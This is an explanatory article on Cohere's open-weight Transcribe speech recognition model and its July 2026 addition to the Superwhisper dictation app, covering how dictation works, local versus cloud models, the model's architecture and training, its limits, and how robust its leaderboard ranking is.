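# Cohere's open-source transcription model in Superwhisper

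## Dictation apps and speech recognition before the partnership

On July 28, 2026, the Toronto dictation app Superwhisper added Cohere Transcribe, a speech recognition model from Cohere, an artificial intelligence company in the same city. The model runs on the user's own device. Superwhisper's announcement, *Superwhisper partners with Cohere to bring Transcribe to local dictation* (James, 2026), presented the pair as an all-Canadian product.

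### From the key press to the text

A dictation app lets people enter text by speaking in any program that accepts typing. The user presses a keyboard shortcut and talks. When the user stops, the app uses a speech recognition model to turn the recording into text, then pastes the text at the cursor. The recognition step is usually called automatic speech recognition, or ASR.

Many apps add a second step. Superwhisper's *Under the hood* describes an optional language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that rewrites the raw transcript to suit the program in use, such as an email app. Neil Chudleigh, the app's founder, said in a podcast interview, Deepgram's *AIMinds #014*, that a user can answer a message aloud and get back a reply with an opening paragraph, bullet points and a sign-off. He also said that if the speaker says four o'clock and then corrects it to three, the language model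 can keep only the correction. Users don't have to say "comma" because the speech model adds punctuation based on pauses and intonation.

The main attraction of dictation is speed. Superwhisper's *Dictation* gives speaking speed as around 150 words a minute and most people's typing speed as near 40, so a 150-word email takes one minute to say and almost four to type. These are a vendor's figures, and a fast typist gains far less. The developer Lynagh (2024), for example, types 136 words a minute. Mistakes also reduce the gain. If the model gets one word in twenty wrong, the same email has seven or eight errors to find and fix.

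### Local and cloud models

A local model runs on the user's own computer or phone. A cloud model runs on a company's servers, so the app has to send the recording there and receive the text back.

Privacy is the clearest difference between local and cloud models. Chudleigh's case for local models starts with people who handle health, legal or government material. What they type stays on the machine, so Chudleigh argues that what they speak should stay there too. With a cloud model, Superwhisper relays the audio through its own server to the model's provider. The company says that the provider cannot see whose account the request came from and that nobody keeps the data for training. Even with a local speech model, the transcript can leave the device if it is sent to a cloud language model for rewriting, which Superwhisper calls a common setup.

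Whether a local or cloud model is faster depends on the machine. Chudleigh recommends cloud models for older or weaker devices because local models use a lot of memory and processing power. A recent laptop can run a model locally, even without an internet connection, such as on a plane.

Someone has to pay for server time for every minute of cloud transcription, whereas local transcription costs the vendor almost nothing once the user has downloaded the model. Some customers want prices to reflect this difference. In *Flat-rate purchase for local-only/BYOK scenarios*, a thread on Superwhisper's feedback board, one user offered a one-time payment of about $30 for a version without the vendor's cloud ("BYOK" means that users bring their own access keys for outside models). Others agreed, but the thread still listed the request as pending.

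Local dictation depends on companies giving their models away. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the list and a suitable program can run it. A model is open-weight if its developer lets people download that list. Cohere and Superwhisper call Transcribe "open source", which is a common but looser use of the term, because Cohere has not released the training data. Outsiders can run and modify the model, but without that data they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

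The list also has to fit into a laptop's memory alongside everything else. Quantization shrinks it by storing each number with fewer bits. Cohere Transcribe has 2 billion parameters, which take up 8 gigabytes at 32 bits each, 4 at 16 bits and 1 at 4 bits. Actual sizes are close to these figures. According to the release notes of another dictation tool, *github goodroot/hyprwhspr v1.25.0*, the 32-bit version takes about 8 GB of memory and the 16-bit version 4 to 5 GB. Superwhisper's 4-bit version is a 1.3 GB download. Rounding the numbers so coarsely can introduce mistakes, and Superwhisper describes the loss as "a little accuracy".

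### Measuring accuracy and speed

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It compares the model's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the model substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "send the draft to Nico before Friday" and the app writes "send draft to Nicole before Friday". The model has deleted "the" and substituted "Nicole" for "Nico", which is two errors in seven spoken words, or an error rate of 28.6%. A lower rate is better, and a model that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

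The measure is also crude. It counts both errors in the example equally, even though no reader would notice the missing "the" and the wrong name could send the draft to the wrong person.

Most published scores for open-weight models come from the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most such models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" are removed, and numbers and spellings standardised, before errors are counted. This is fair to models that write in different styles, but it means a model can score well and still produce dictated text without full stops.

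RTFx measures transcription speed as the length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it. A model that transcribes a minute of speech in three seconds has an RTFx of 20. The figure means little unless the hardware is known. Srivastav and colleagues ran every open model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, with up to 64 recordings at a time, whereas a person dictating on a laptop has only one. They warn that the absolute numbers may not carry over to other machines.

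### Whisper and Parakeet

OpenAI's Whisper, released with open weights in 2022, made local dictation practical. It handled 99 languages and came in several sizes. *Local models*, in the documentation for the rival app OpenWhispr, lists versions from about 75 megabytes upwards. Volunteers soon wrote whisper.cpp, which runs Whisper efficiently on ordinary computers. Small developers could then build on a good speech recognizer without training one or renting servers.

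Whisper users had to choose between fast, inaccurate versions and slow, accurate ones. Nvidia's Parakeet speech models, which have about 600 million parameters compared with 1.55 billion for the largest Whisper, greatly reduced that trade-off. Much of their speed comes from the decoder, the part of the model that writes the text. Whisper's decoder is a large network that has to run once for every word fragment. Parakeet's is much lighter, and it predicts each fragment together with the length of sound it covers, so it can skip ahead. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) found that light decoders of this type were 10 to 100 times as fast as those built on language models but made slightly more errors.

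The table shows Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard results from March 27, 2026, alongside results from Superwhisper's own tests on an Apple M4, a current laptop chip.

| Model | Download | WER, leaderboard | RTFx, A100 | WER, Superwhisper | RTFx, Apple M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, smallest version | 75 MB | – | – | 20.3% | 126 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.6 GB | 7.83% | 200 | 10.9% | 9.4 |
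| Whisper Large v3 | 3.0 GB | 7.44% | 146 | 13.0% | 6.1 |
| Parakeet v2 (English only) | 476 MB | 6.05% | 3,390 | 10.4% | 133 |
| Parakeet v3 (multilingual) | 494 MB | 6.32% | 3,330 | 10.7% | 118 |

The two sets of error rates come from different recordings, so they can only be compared within a column. In Superwhisper's figures, Parakeet v3 is about as fast as the smallest Whisper model and about as accurate as Large v3 Turbo. Its accuracy lead over Turbo is a point and a half on the leaderboard but only 0.2 points in Superwhisper's figures. A person dictating would notice the difference in speed more, since at these rates Turbo takes about a second to transcribe a ten-second remark and Parakeet takes less than a tenth of a second. Cloud models were still more accurate. Superwhisper's own, S1-Voice, had an error rate of 6.6% on the same recordings and ran at 26 times real time.

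Parakeet's first widely used version transcribed only English. Version 3 has a slightly higher error rate in English but covers 25 languages by the leaderboard's count, and that breadth made it a sensible default. Whisper Notes, an app named after the older model, moved its Mac version to Parakeet v3, citing size and speed. It also wrongly credits Parakeet with first place on the leaderboard; in March 2026, version 2 was tenth and version 3 was lower. VoiceInk's *Recommended Models* ranks a further-trained version of Parakeet v3 first for local use, while OpenWhispr still uses Whisper by default. Parakeet was Superwhisper's baseline local model when the partnership with Cohere began.

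Parakeet has faults that matter particularly for dictation. Before it offered Cohere's model, Superwhisper told its users that Parakeet tends to make punctuation errors and sometimes produces text that wasn't spoken when the recording is a single word. The leaderboard would not count the punctuation errors.

### The two companies

Chudleigh came to speech software from marketing. In 2014 he and three co-founders started PartnerStack, which helps software companies track and pay the people who recommend their products, and he worked on it for nearly ten years. Superwhisper was a side project. He dictated a lot on his phone, thought Apple's dictation was "very, very bad", and built a tool for his own use from the models then available. Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, lists the first release as July 2023 and the iPhone version as April 2024. At first the app worked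 only offline. It later added cloud models, including some from Deepgram, which runs the podcast where Chudleigh told this story.

By July 2026 Superwhisper ran on Macs, Windows PCs and iPhones, and there is now an Android version. Users could run Whisper or Parakeet on the device, or use cloud models from Superwhisper, Deepgram and ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' live transcription model had arrived on July 6.

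Superwhisper's *Plans & Pricing* lists a free plan with unlimited dictation on local Whisper models. The paid plan, Pro, costs $8.49 a month, $84.99 a year or $249.99 once, so the one-time payment is about the price of three years on the yearly plan. Pro adds the cloud models, the rewriting step and Parakeet, a local model that Nvidia gives away for free. The pricing documentation includes the larger Whisper models in the free plan, but the company's *Under the hood* page lists them under Pro.

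Individual users once brought in 80 to 90 percent of the company's revenue, but by July 2026 business plans accounted for 40 percent, its head of go-to-market, Nico DiPlacido, told the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit (*Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI*).

Since its founding in 2019, Cohere has built language models mainly for businesses, and it also sells to governments. The company's description on Product Hunt's *Cohere* presents security as the selling point. Customers can run the models on public, private or hybrid clouds, so a bank, for example, can keep its documents on machines it controls. BetaKit contrasts Cohere's aim of useful AI for the workplace with the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at all kinds of tasks. A speech model that runs on an employee's laptop fits that business well enough, even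 if Cohere earns nothing directly from the download.

### Talking to coding agents

Doctors, lawyers and people with injured hands have long used dictation. The newer customers are programmers, who now spend much of their day giving instructions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. These instructions are ordinary prose, which dictation handles well.

Dictating instructions to an AI became famous as a habit on February 2, 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by instructing an AI and hardly looking at the code. Karpathy added that he spoke his instructions through Superwhisper, which let him "barely even touch the keyboard". The company has emphasized this in its marketing, but it can be confirmed independently because the programmer Willison (2025) copied the post, including Superwhisper's name, onto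 a weblog four days later.

Some developers had started dictating their prompts earlier. In October 2024 Lynagh passed on advice from a colleague who used Superwhisper, which was to tell the model everything you would tell a junior colleague, rambling for minutes if necessary and correcting yourself aloud instead of recording again. The colleague's advice was that prompts should feel absurdly long. Superwhisper's *Voice coding* makes the related point that people who type their prompts tend to be terse. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible, because an agent usually does better with more context and speaking makes context easier to provide. An agent can also often work out what a misheard word was meant to be, while a client may not forgive the same error in an email. Names of files and functions are probably an exception, since they are harder to guess.

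### The market in mid-2026

By the summer of 2026 there were many of these apps. daily.dev's *The best AI dictation apps, tested and ranked*, a summary of a TechCrunch roundup, names ten, including Wispr Flow, Willow, Aqua, VoiceInk and Superwhisper. Apple and Microsoft include simpler dictation in their operating systems for free. Most of the independent developers were small. O'Leary, comparing the apps for Product Hunt, found modest start-up funding for Aqua and Willow and no public record of investment in most of the others.

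Wispr Flow was the exception. Its maker, Wispr, had raised about $81 million. Investors had valued the company at $700 million in November 2025, according to Reuters, as cited by Dina (2026) in *Wispr Series B hits $2bn as Menlo bets the text box dies*. When BetaKit covered Superwhisper's news in July, it called Wispr Flow the market leader and mentioned talks that would value Wispr at $2 billion. On August 17, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation* that Wispr had raised $280 million at that valuation and had millions of individual users and 100,000 business customers.

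Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, told Garfinkle that "dictation is how you get in the door" and that the larger opportunity is in how ordinary people give instructions to AI. Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing the same opportunity.

Superwhisper could not match that spending, so it competed on price and on-device transcription. It lists its own price as $8.49 a month and Wispr Flow's as $15, and describes Wispr Flow as cloud-only. To compete this way, Superwhisper needed an on-device model good enough that customers would not want a cloud model instead.

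## March 2026: how Cohere Transcribe works

Cohere released Transcribe, its first audio model, on March 26, 2026, four months before Superwhisper added it. Cohere (2026) described the plan as scaling up "a simple recipe". Most of that recipe comes from published work by Nvidia, the maker of Parakeet. OpenVoiceOS's *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, the notes to an independent conversion of the model, reports that the configuration reuses the settings for Parakeet's encoder and that the decoder takes exactly the same prompt as Canary, another Nvidia speech model. The converted model runs in software written for Canary with no changes. Cohere spent most of its development time on the training data instead.

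### From sound to spectrogram

Suppose someone dictates for ten seconds, about 25 words at an ordinary speaking speed. A microphone typically measures the sound wave 44,100 or 48,000 times a second. Transcribe takes 16,000 measurements a second on a single channel, so, according to Cohere's model card, the software first resamples the recording to 16 kHz and averages stereo channels into one. This turns the ten seconds of speech into a list of 160,000 numbers. A 16 kHz recording holds frequencies up to 8 kHz, which is enough to tell speech sounds apart.

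These numbers are awkward to work with because the same vowel produces a different list each time someone says it. The software therefore converts them into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, the documentation for running the model in its Transformers library, gives the settings. The software takes a 25-millisecond slice, measures its frequencies with a Fourier transform, moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. It then groups the frequencies into 128 bands on the Mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low pitches and wide ones for high. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy so that very loud sounds don't swamp quiet ones. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, which for this remark has 1,000 time steps, or frames, of 128 numbers each.

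### The encoder

The encoder turns the spectrogram into a more useful description of the speech. The operation that takes the most computation is self-attention, which compares every frame with every other frame. For 1,000 frames, each layer makes a million comparisons, and a recording twice as long needs four times as many.

Transcribe's encoder is a Fast Conformer, a design that researchers at Nvidia developed to reduce this cost (Rekesh, Koluguri et al., 2023, *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*). It begins with three convolution layers that each halve the number of frames. One frame then covers 80 milliseconds instead of 10, and the ten-second remark shrinks from 1,000 frames to 125. Attention now needs about 15,600 comparisons per layer.

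The older Conformer shortened the sequence only fourfold. Rekesh and colleagues changed a 115-million-parameter version of it one part at a time. Halving the sequence once more raised the encoder's speed from 169 to 303 speech samples a second, and convolutions that needed less computation raised it to 467. The error rate on their test recordings fell from 5.19% to 4.99%, so the shorter sequence did not reduce accuracy.

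The shortened input then passes through 48 layers with the same structure, each combining attention with convolution. *Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, introduced this combination. Convolution applies one small filter to a few neighbouring frames at a time, which suits short details such as the burst of air in a "t". Attention can connect sounds that are seconds apart, which helps the model use the rest of the sentence to distinguish words that sound the same, such as "two" and "too".

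If x is the layer's input, a Conformer layer computes the following:

a = x + ½ FeedForward₁(x)

b = a + Attention(a)

c = b + Convolution(b)

output = Normalize(c + ½ FeedForward₂(c))

The feed-forward parts are small networks that process each frame separately. Every step adds its result to its input, so earlier information survives through many layers. Gulati and colleagues tested the design by turning it back into an ordinary transformer piece by piece. Removing the convolution raised the error rate on the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings from 4.5% to 4.9%. Convolution also worked slightly better after attention than before it.

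### The decoder

The decoder writes the transcript from the encoder's 125 frames, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the decoder's vocabulary has 16,384 of them. The decoder starts from a short prompt that gives the language and specifies whether to use punctuation. At each step it uses the text so far and the encoder's frames to calculate a probability for every token. The software normally adds the most probable token to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a token that marks the end. A 25-word remark might take 35 steps.

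Cohere gave the encoder more than 90% of the parameters because the encoder processes all the frames of the remark in a single pass. The decoder, like Whisper's, runs once per token and can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one. It therefore runs 35 times for this remark, and each of its parameters adds to the delay every time.

The model's dimensions are public, so the share is easy to check. KevinLi11, in *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, a version for Huawei chips, lists 48 encoder layers with a width of 1,280 and 8 decoder layers with a width of 1,024. A standard Conformer layer of width d has about 24d² parameters and a standard decoder layer about 16d²:

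Encoder: 48 × 24 × 1,280² ≈ 1.89 billion

Decoder: 8 × 16 × 1,024² ≈ 0.13 billion

The tables that convert between tokens and numbers add about 0.03 billion to the decoder. The encoder's share comes to roughly 92%.

Cohere took the idea of a small decoder from earlier work, including an Nvidia experiment. Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models*, found that Canary-1B spent most of its running time in the decoder. They cut the decoder from 24 layers to 4, which raised the RTFx from 345 to 1,097 on the same graphics card but made the output less accurate, especially in translation. They then enlarged the encoder from 24 layers to 32, which recovered the lost accuracy and lowered the RTFx only to 992. The final model was nearly three times as fast as the original, with about the same word error rate, 6.5%.

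In the same experiment, training with the small decoder became unstable when the data included bad machine translations, a problem the version with the large decoder hadn't had. Żelasko and colleagues suggest that a small decoder may be more sensitive to wrong labels. If so, Cohere's choice of architecture made clean training data more important.

### Text language models and transducers

Several of Transcribe's closest competitors use a much larger decoder. Their developers attach an encoder to an existing text language model. The larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, for example, has an encoder with 300 million parameters and a text model with 1.7 billion, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). That is almost the reverse of Cohere's proportions, and about ten times as many parameters run for each token as in Transcribe.

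IBM's Granite 4.0 1B Speech has a similar structure. Codesota's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech*, a copy of IBM's model card, describes an encoder of 16 Conformer blocks, an adapter that condenses the encoder's output to ten frames a second, and a text model of about a billion parameters that IBM fine-tuned for speech. IBM's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech* (2026) reports using speculative decoding to reduce the delay from the large decoder. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together.

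Cohere argues that a transcription model that starts from a text model is cheaper to train but slower and more expensive to run. IBM's figures support the claim about training. Its speech training took 30 days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is little hardware for a competitive model. Cohere hasn't published its own training cost.

A text model has other advantages. Its training text included many names and technical terms, which the Qwen team says helps with unusual words and noisy recordings. Qwen3-ASR also accepts background text in its prompt, and Granite accepts a list of keywords, so a user can supply the spelling of a colleague's name in advance. Cohere documents only two prompt settings for Transcribe, language and punctuation.

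A text model can also mistake speech for an instruction. If someone dictates "translate this into French", the correct output is those words, not a translation. The Qwen team had to train its model specifically to ignore instructions. Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch, and only to transcribe, so it never learned to follow instructions. This matters to people who dictate prompts for coding agents, because nearly everything they dictate is an instruction.

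Parakeet is a transducer, which processes a recording in order. Its encoder belongs to the same Fast Conformer family as Transcribe's. A small prediction network summarises the most recent text, and a joiner combines that summary with one frame of sound. The joiner outputs either a token or a blank, and in an ordinary transducer a blank means moving on to the next frame. *Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) added the length prediction that lets Parakeet skip frames. In the paper's tests, skipping frames made transcription 2.2 times as fast on clear English audiobooks and up to 2.8 times as fast on German ones, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the long skips were in pauses.

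Transcribe's decoder can use any part of the recording at each step, while Parakeet's joiner processes one frame at a time. Transcribe's decoder is also larger and can capture more about how sentences are usually worded, which should help with punctuation and words that sound alike. These differences make Transcribe slower than Parakeet v3. On the Open ASR Leaderboard's hardware, Transcribe has an RTFx of 525, compared with more than 3,300 for Parakeet v3 and 280 for Granite.

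| | Cohere Transcribe | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Granite 4.0 1B Speech | Parakeet v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the text | Small attention decoder | Text language model | Text language model | Transducer |
| Encoder parameters | About 1.9 billion | 0.3 billion | Not stated | Nearly all of 0.6 billion |
| Parameters run per token | About 0.17 billion | 1.7 billion | About 1 billion | Very few |
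| Languages | 14 | 30, plus 22 Chinese dialects | 6 | 25 |
| Audio for speech recognition training | 500,000 hours | 40 million hours for the encoder, mostly Chinese and English | About 82,000 hours | About 660,000 hours |

The training totals are not directly comparable. Software generated the transcripts for Qwen's 40 million hours, and Qwen's later training stages also used other data. Granite's total includes 9,600 hours of artificial Japanese speech.

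### Training

Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch, which means that all 2 billion parameters started without anything learned from an earlier model. The training material was half a million hours of recordings with transcripts, or about 57 years of continuous sound. For each recording, the model had to predict the transcript one token at a time, and the training program scored its predictions with a measure called cross-entropy:

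loss = −Σ log p(correct token | audio, earlier tokens)

The loss is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole collection.

Cohere built the vocabulary from samples of its own multilingual training data, using a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several, which keeps the number of decoder steps down. The model can spell out any character missing from the vocabulary as raw bytes.

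Cohere also mixed background noise into the recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 decibels. At 30 decibels, the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, as in a quiet office. At 0 decibels, the two have equal power, and the speech is hard to understand even for a human listener.

Some useful public collections, such as Multilingual LibriSpeech, have transcripts with no capital letters or punctuation. The punctuation setting let Cohere train on them without teaching the model to leave punctuation out some of the time. During training, the prompt specified each transcript's style, a technique Cohere took from Canary. Punctuation is on by default.

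After several rounds of studying the model's errors, Cohere added synthetic data. It also filtered parts of the collection with an internal cleaning system and checked for test recordings that had ended up in the training data.

### What Cohere released and what it kept

Cohere hasn't released the training recordings or listed their sources, and it calls its method of balancing them proprietary.

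Balancing means deciding how often the model sees each kind of recording. Nvidia has published its own method for Parakeet v3 and the second version of Canary. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, had about 285,000 hours of English but only 790 of Ukrainian. If they had sampled in proportion to the hours, the model would have met English 361 times as often. They instead gave each language a weight of

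w = (hours in that language / total hours)^β

where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, for instance, English would come up only 19 times as often as Ukrainian. A lower value helps small languages, at the cost of repeating the same few recordings more often. Choices like this affect which languages a model handles well, and Cohere's are unknown.

Nvidia and IBM also name the collections they used. IBM's card lists the hours for each one, and IBM's *Granite Speech* advertises "full transparency into its training data". For Transcribe, outsiders can't verify Cohere's claim that it kept the test recordings out of the training data, or tell which accents or professions the training speech covered.

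Cohere released Transcribe under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including in a paid product. An app maker such as Superwhisper needed no special deal to ship it. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they changed, but they don't have to publish their modifications. Cohere gives no warranty. Its listing on Dell's model site requires users to request access before downloading, but the licence allows anyone who already has a copy to share it.

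### Long recordings and busy servers

Transcribe processes at most 35 seconds of audio at a time. At 150 words a minute, that is nearly 90 words, enough for many dictated messages. Qwen3-ASR accepts 20 minutes.

Hugging Face's software looks for quiet places to cut longer recordings. It examines the last five seconds of each 35-second stretch in steps of a tenth of a second and cuts at the step with the least energy. The next piece starts where the last one ended. Once the model has transcribed the pieces, the software joins the texts in order, with spaces where the language uses them. A 55-minute business call, the example on Cohere's model card, becomes roughly 95 to 110 pieces.

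Cutting at a quiet moment usually avoids splitting a word, but a quiet tenth of a second isn't always the end of a sentence. The model transcribes each piece without the text of the previous one, so it may add an unwanted full stop at the end of a piece or capital at the start of the next. In *Can Cohere somehow handle punctuation and capitalization on chunk boundaries?*, a user who split recordings with a separate tool reported this kind of inconsistency, although the words remained very accurate.

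The model also can't show text while the person is still talking. *Cohere Transcribe*, sherpa-onnx's guide to another converted version, lists it as a non-streaming model. The encoder's attention uses sound from both earlier and later in the recording, so the encoder needs the whole piece of audio before it starts.

Cohere also changed vLLM, an open-source program that serves AI models to many users at once. This helps companies that run Transcribe on servers but makes no difference to someone dictating on a laptop. vLLM was designed mainly for text models, and it padded every recording in a group to a fixed length, so the processor spent time on the padding. Cohere rewrote the scheduling so that recordings of different lengths can run together with little padding, and packed the encoder's output tightly before passing it to the decoder. These changes made throughput up to twice as high,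 and Cohere contributed them to the public version of vLLM.

### Known limits

Transcribe handles one language at a time, which the user or the app has to choose before transcription starts. It supports English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Cohere trained the model with the language already stated in the prompt, so it didn't learn to identify the language. Qwen3-ASR has to identify the language because its output begins with the language's name.

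**Mixed-language speech.** Cohere expects each recording to stay in one language and says results on mixed speech are inconsistent. It has seen the model correctly transcribe English mixed with another language, but didn't train it to do this. Cohere's later Arabic version is designed to handle conversations that mix Arabic and English.

Speech that mixes languages is difficult for other systems too. *CoSE-E* (2026) tested eight leading systems on 1,212 workplace utterances in five language pairs. Word error rates rose significantly in 63% of the comparisons, but the errors had a significant effect on answers to follow-up questions in only 15%. The serious mistakes tended to be in identifiers, server names and web addresses, which programmers often dictate.

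**The model produces only text, without timestamps or speaker labels.** A transducer ties each token to a frame, so the time of each word is easy to recover. An attention decoder has no such fixed link, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) explains in its comparison of speech model designs. Nvidia's second Canary and Qwen3-ASR work around this by using a separate model to match words to times. Speaker labels would need training examples that mark who is talking. Averaging stereo into one channel also discards a useful clue when two people have separate microphones. A modified version of the model, syvai's *cohere-transcribe-diarize*, is tagged for both timestamps and speaker labels. Neither feature matters much for dictating an email, but meeting transcripts usually need both.

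**Invented text.** Cohere warns that Transcribe is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds". A fan or a faint hum can produce words that nobody said, usually called hallucinations. This can happen because the decoder continues text plausibly, even when the audio contains no speech. *Too Good to Be True* attributes Whisper's hallucinations partly to its large decoder, which has learned a lot about language in general. Transcribe's decoder is small, but it evidently still hallucinates.

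The training may have contributed. Cohere describes adding noise to speech, but those recordings still contain words to transcribe. It doesn't mention training on recordings without speech. Sekoyan and colleagues trained Nvidia's models on 36,000 hours of such recordings, paired with empty transcripts, so that the models would learn when to write nothing. The Qwen team also trained its model on non-speech sound and taught it to report that it had found no language.

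Another possible cause is how the spectrogram is prepared. Hugging Face's code rescales every recording so that each frequency band has an average of zero and the same spread. This evens out differences between microphones, but a faint hum in an empty room also reaches the encoder on the same numerical scale as a voice.

Cohere recommends filtering audio before it reaches the model. A noise gate blocks sound below a set volume, while voice activity detection (VAD) uses a small separate model to pass on only the stretches that contain speech. Transcribe includes neither, so each app has to add its own.

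## March to July 2026: what the accuracy scores show

On March 26, the day of its release, Cohere Transcribe ranked first for English on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an average word error rate of 5.42%. Scribe v1, a closed model from the video-call company Zoom, came second with 5.47%, a difference of one error per 2,000 words. Cohere called its model's accuracy state of the art.

### How the ranking works

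Hugging Face scores each model on eight collections of recorded English, cut into clips that rarely exceed 30 seconds. The error rates below (in percent) are from Cohere's model card, and the descriptions and hours of audio are from Srivastav and colleagues.

| Dataset | Speech | Hours | Cohere Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | Granite 4.0 1B | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | 8.15 | 10.03 | 8.44 | 15.95 |
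| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | 10.84 | 9.53 | 8.48 | 11.29 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | 9.33 | 9.61 | 10.14 | 10.02 |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 2.01 |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | 2.37 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 3.91 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | 3.08 | 1.59 | 3.89 | 2.94 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | 2.49 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.86 |
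| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 | 5.87 | 5.37 | 5.84 | 9.54 |
| Average | | | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 7.44 |

None of these collections consists of dictation. In most of them people are talking to other people, and in LibriSpeech they are reading books aloud.

The scoring program deletes fillers like "um" before counting errors, but AMI's transcripts keep other disfluencies, such as repeated words and self-corrections, which can still affect the score. If someone in a meeting says "we, we should start" and a model writes "we should start", the program can count a missing word, even though most people who dictate would prefer the tidier version.

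The ranking uses a plain average of eight collections, so TED-LIUM's 3 hours count as much as SPGISpeech's 100. Weighting the March scores by hours would reverse the order of the top two models. Zoom would lead by about 4.3% to 5.0%, because its model makes half as many errors on the largest set. That weighting isn't obviously fairer, since the hours mostly reflect what researchers were able to collect.

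Developers submit their own results along with the scripts that produced them, and Hugging Face runs the scripts before it updates the table. This makes the scores more trustworthy than a vendor's private test, but a model may still have been trained on the test recordings, which anyone can download. As a partial safeguard, the leaderboard includes TED-LIUM, whose licence forbids commercial use and should keep it out of the training data for commercial products.

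### Does first place hold up?

Readers usually take "state of the art" to mean more than a slightly better average. *Position* (Oh, 2026) proposes three simple checks on such claims. For each dataset, δ is the rival's error rate minus the model's, so a positive δ means the model did better.

Win rate = datasets with δ > 0 / all datasets

Effect size = average of δ / standard deviation of δ

Breakdown point = fewest datasets whose removal reverses the order / all datasets

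Oh calls a comparison fragile if the win rate is 60% or less, or if either of the other two values is 0.2 or less. The thresholds are lenient. For instance, an effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large.

Oh's analysis of this leaderboard used a snapshot from October 2025, before Transcribe existed. The results below are a new calculation that applies Oh's formulas to the March 26 scores.

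| Transcribe compared with | Average lead (points) | Datasets won | Effect size | Removals that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 0.05 | 5 of 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 0.10 | 6 of 8 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2.02 | 7 of 8 | 0.78 | 7 |

Transcribe's lead over Zoom narrowly passes the first check and fails the other two. Without the AMI meetings, Zoom leads with 4.82% to Transcribe's 5.03%. Removing either TED-LIUM or the noisier LibriSpeech set also puts Zoom ahead. Transcribe's lead over Granite likewise disappears without GigaSpeech or without SPGISpeech. Transcribe ranked first on March 26, but these scores don't show that it was more accurate than either rival.

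Transcribe's advantage over Whisper passes all three checks. Whisper does better only on SPGISpeech, by 0.14 points. Almost half of the total difference comes from AMI, where Whisper makes nearly twice as many errors, but Transcribe still leads by 1.2 points without that set. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, gives a p-value of about 0.02 against Whisper and 0.95 against Zoom, so a difference like the one between Transcribe and Zoom would be unremarkable if the two models were equally good.

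Close results are normal on this leaderboard. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models in October 2025 and found that 46% of the 190 comparisons were fragile. Only 9% of the pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test, partly because eight datasets is a small sample. The first-place model then led by 0.11 points, about twice Cohere's lead in March.

Oh accepts that someone who simply needs a good model can reasonably pick the one with the best average. The comparison with Zoom hardly mattered for Superwhisper, because nobody outside Zoom can download Scribe and put it on a laptop. In the app, Transcribe would join Whisper and Parakeet. It led Parakeet v3 by 0.9 points, which would mean between one and two fewer errors in a 150-word email if the models' error rates in dictation matched those on the test recordings.

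### Long recordings and other languages

The leaderboard ranks long English recordings separately. Srivastav and colleagues list Transcribe fifth in that ranking, with an error rate of 9.73%, behind four closed systems and ahead of every other open model. Parakeet v3 had 10.7% and Whisper Large v3 Turbo 11.0%. The best closed system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had 7.32%, which is 2.41 points lower than Transcribe and a much larger gap than any near the top of the main ranking.

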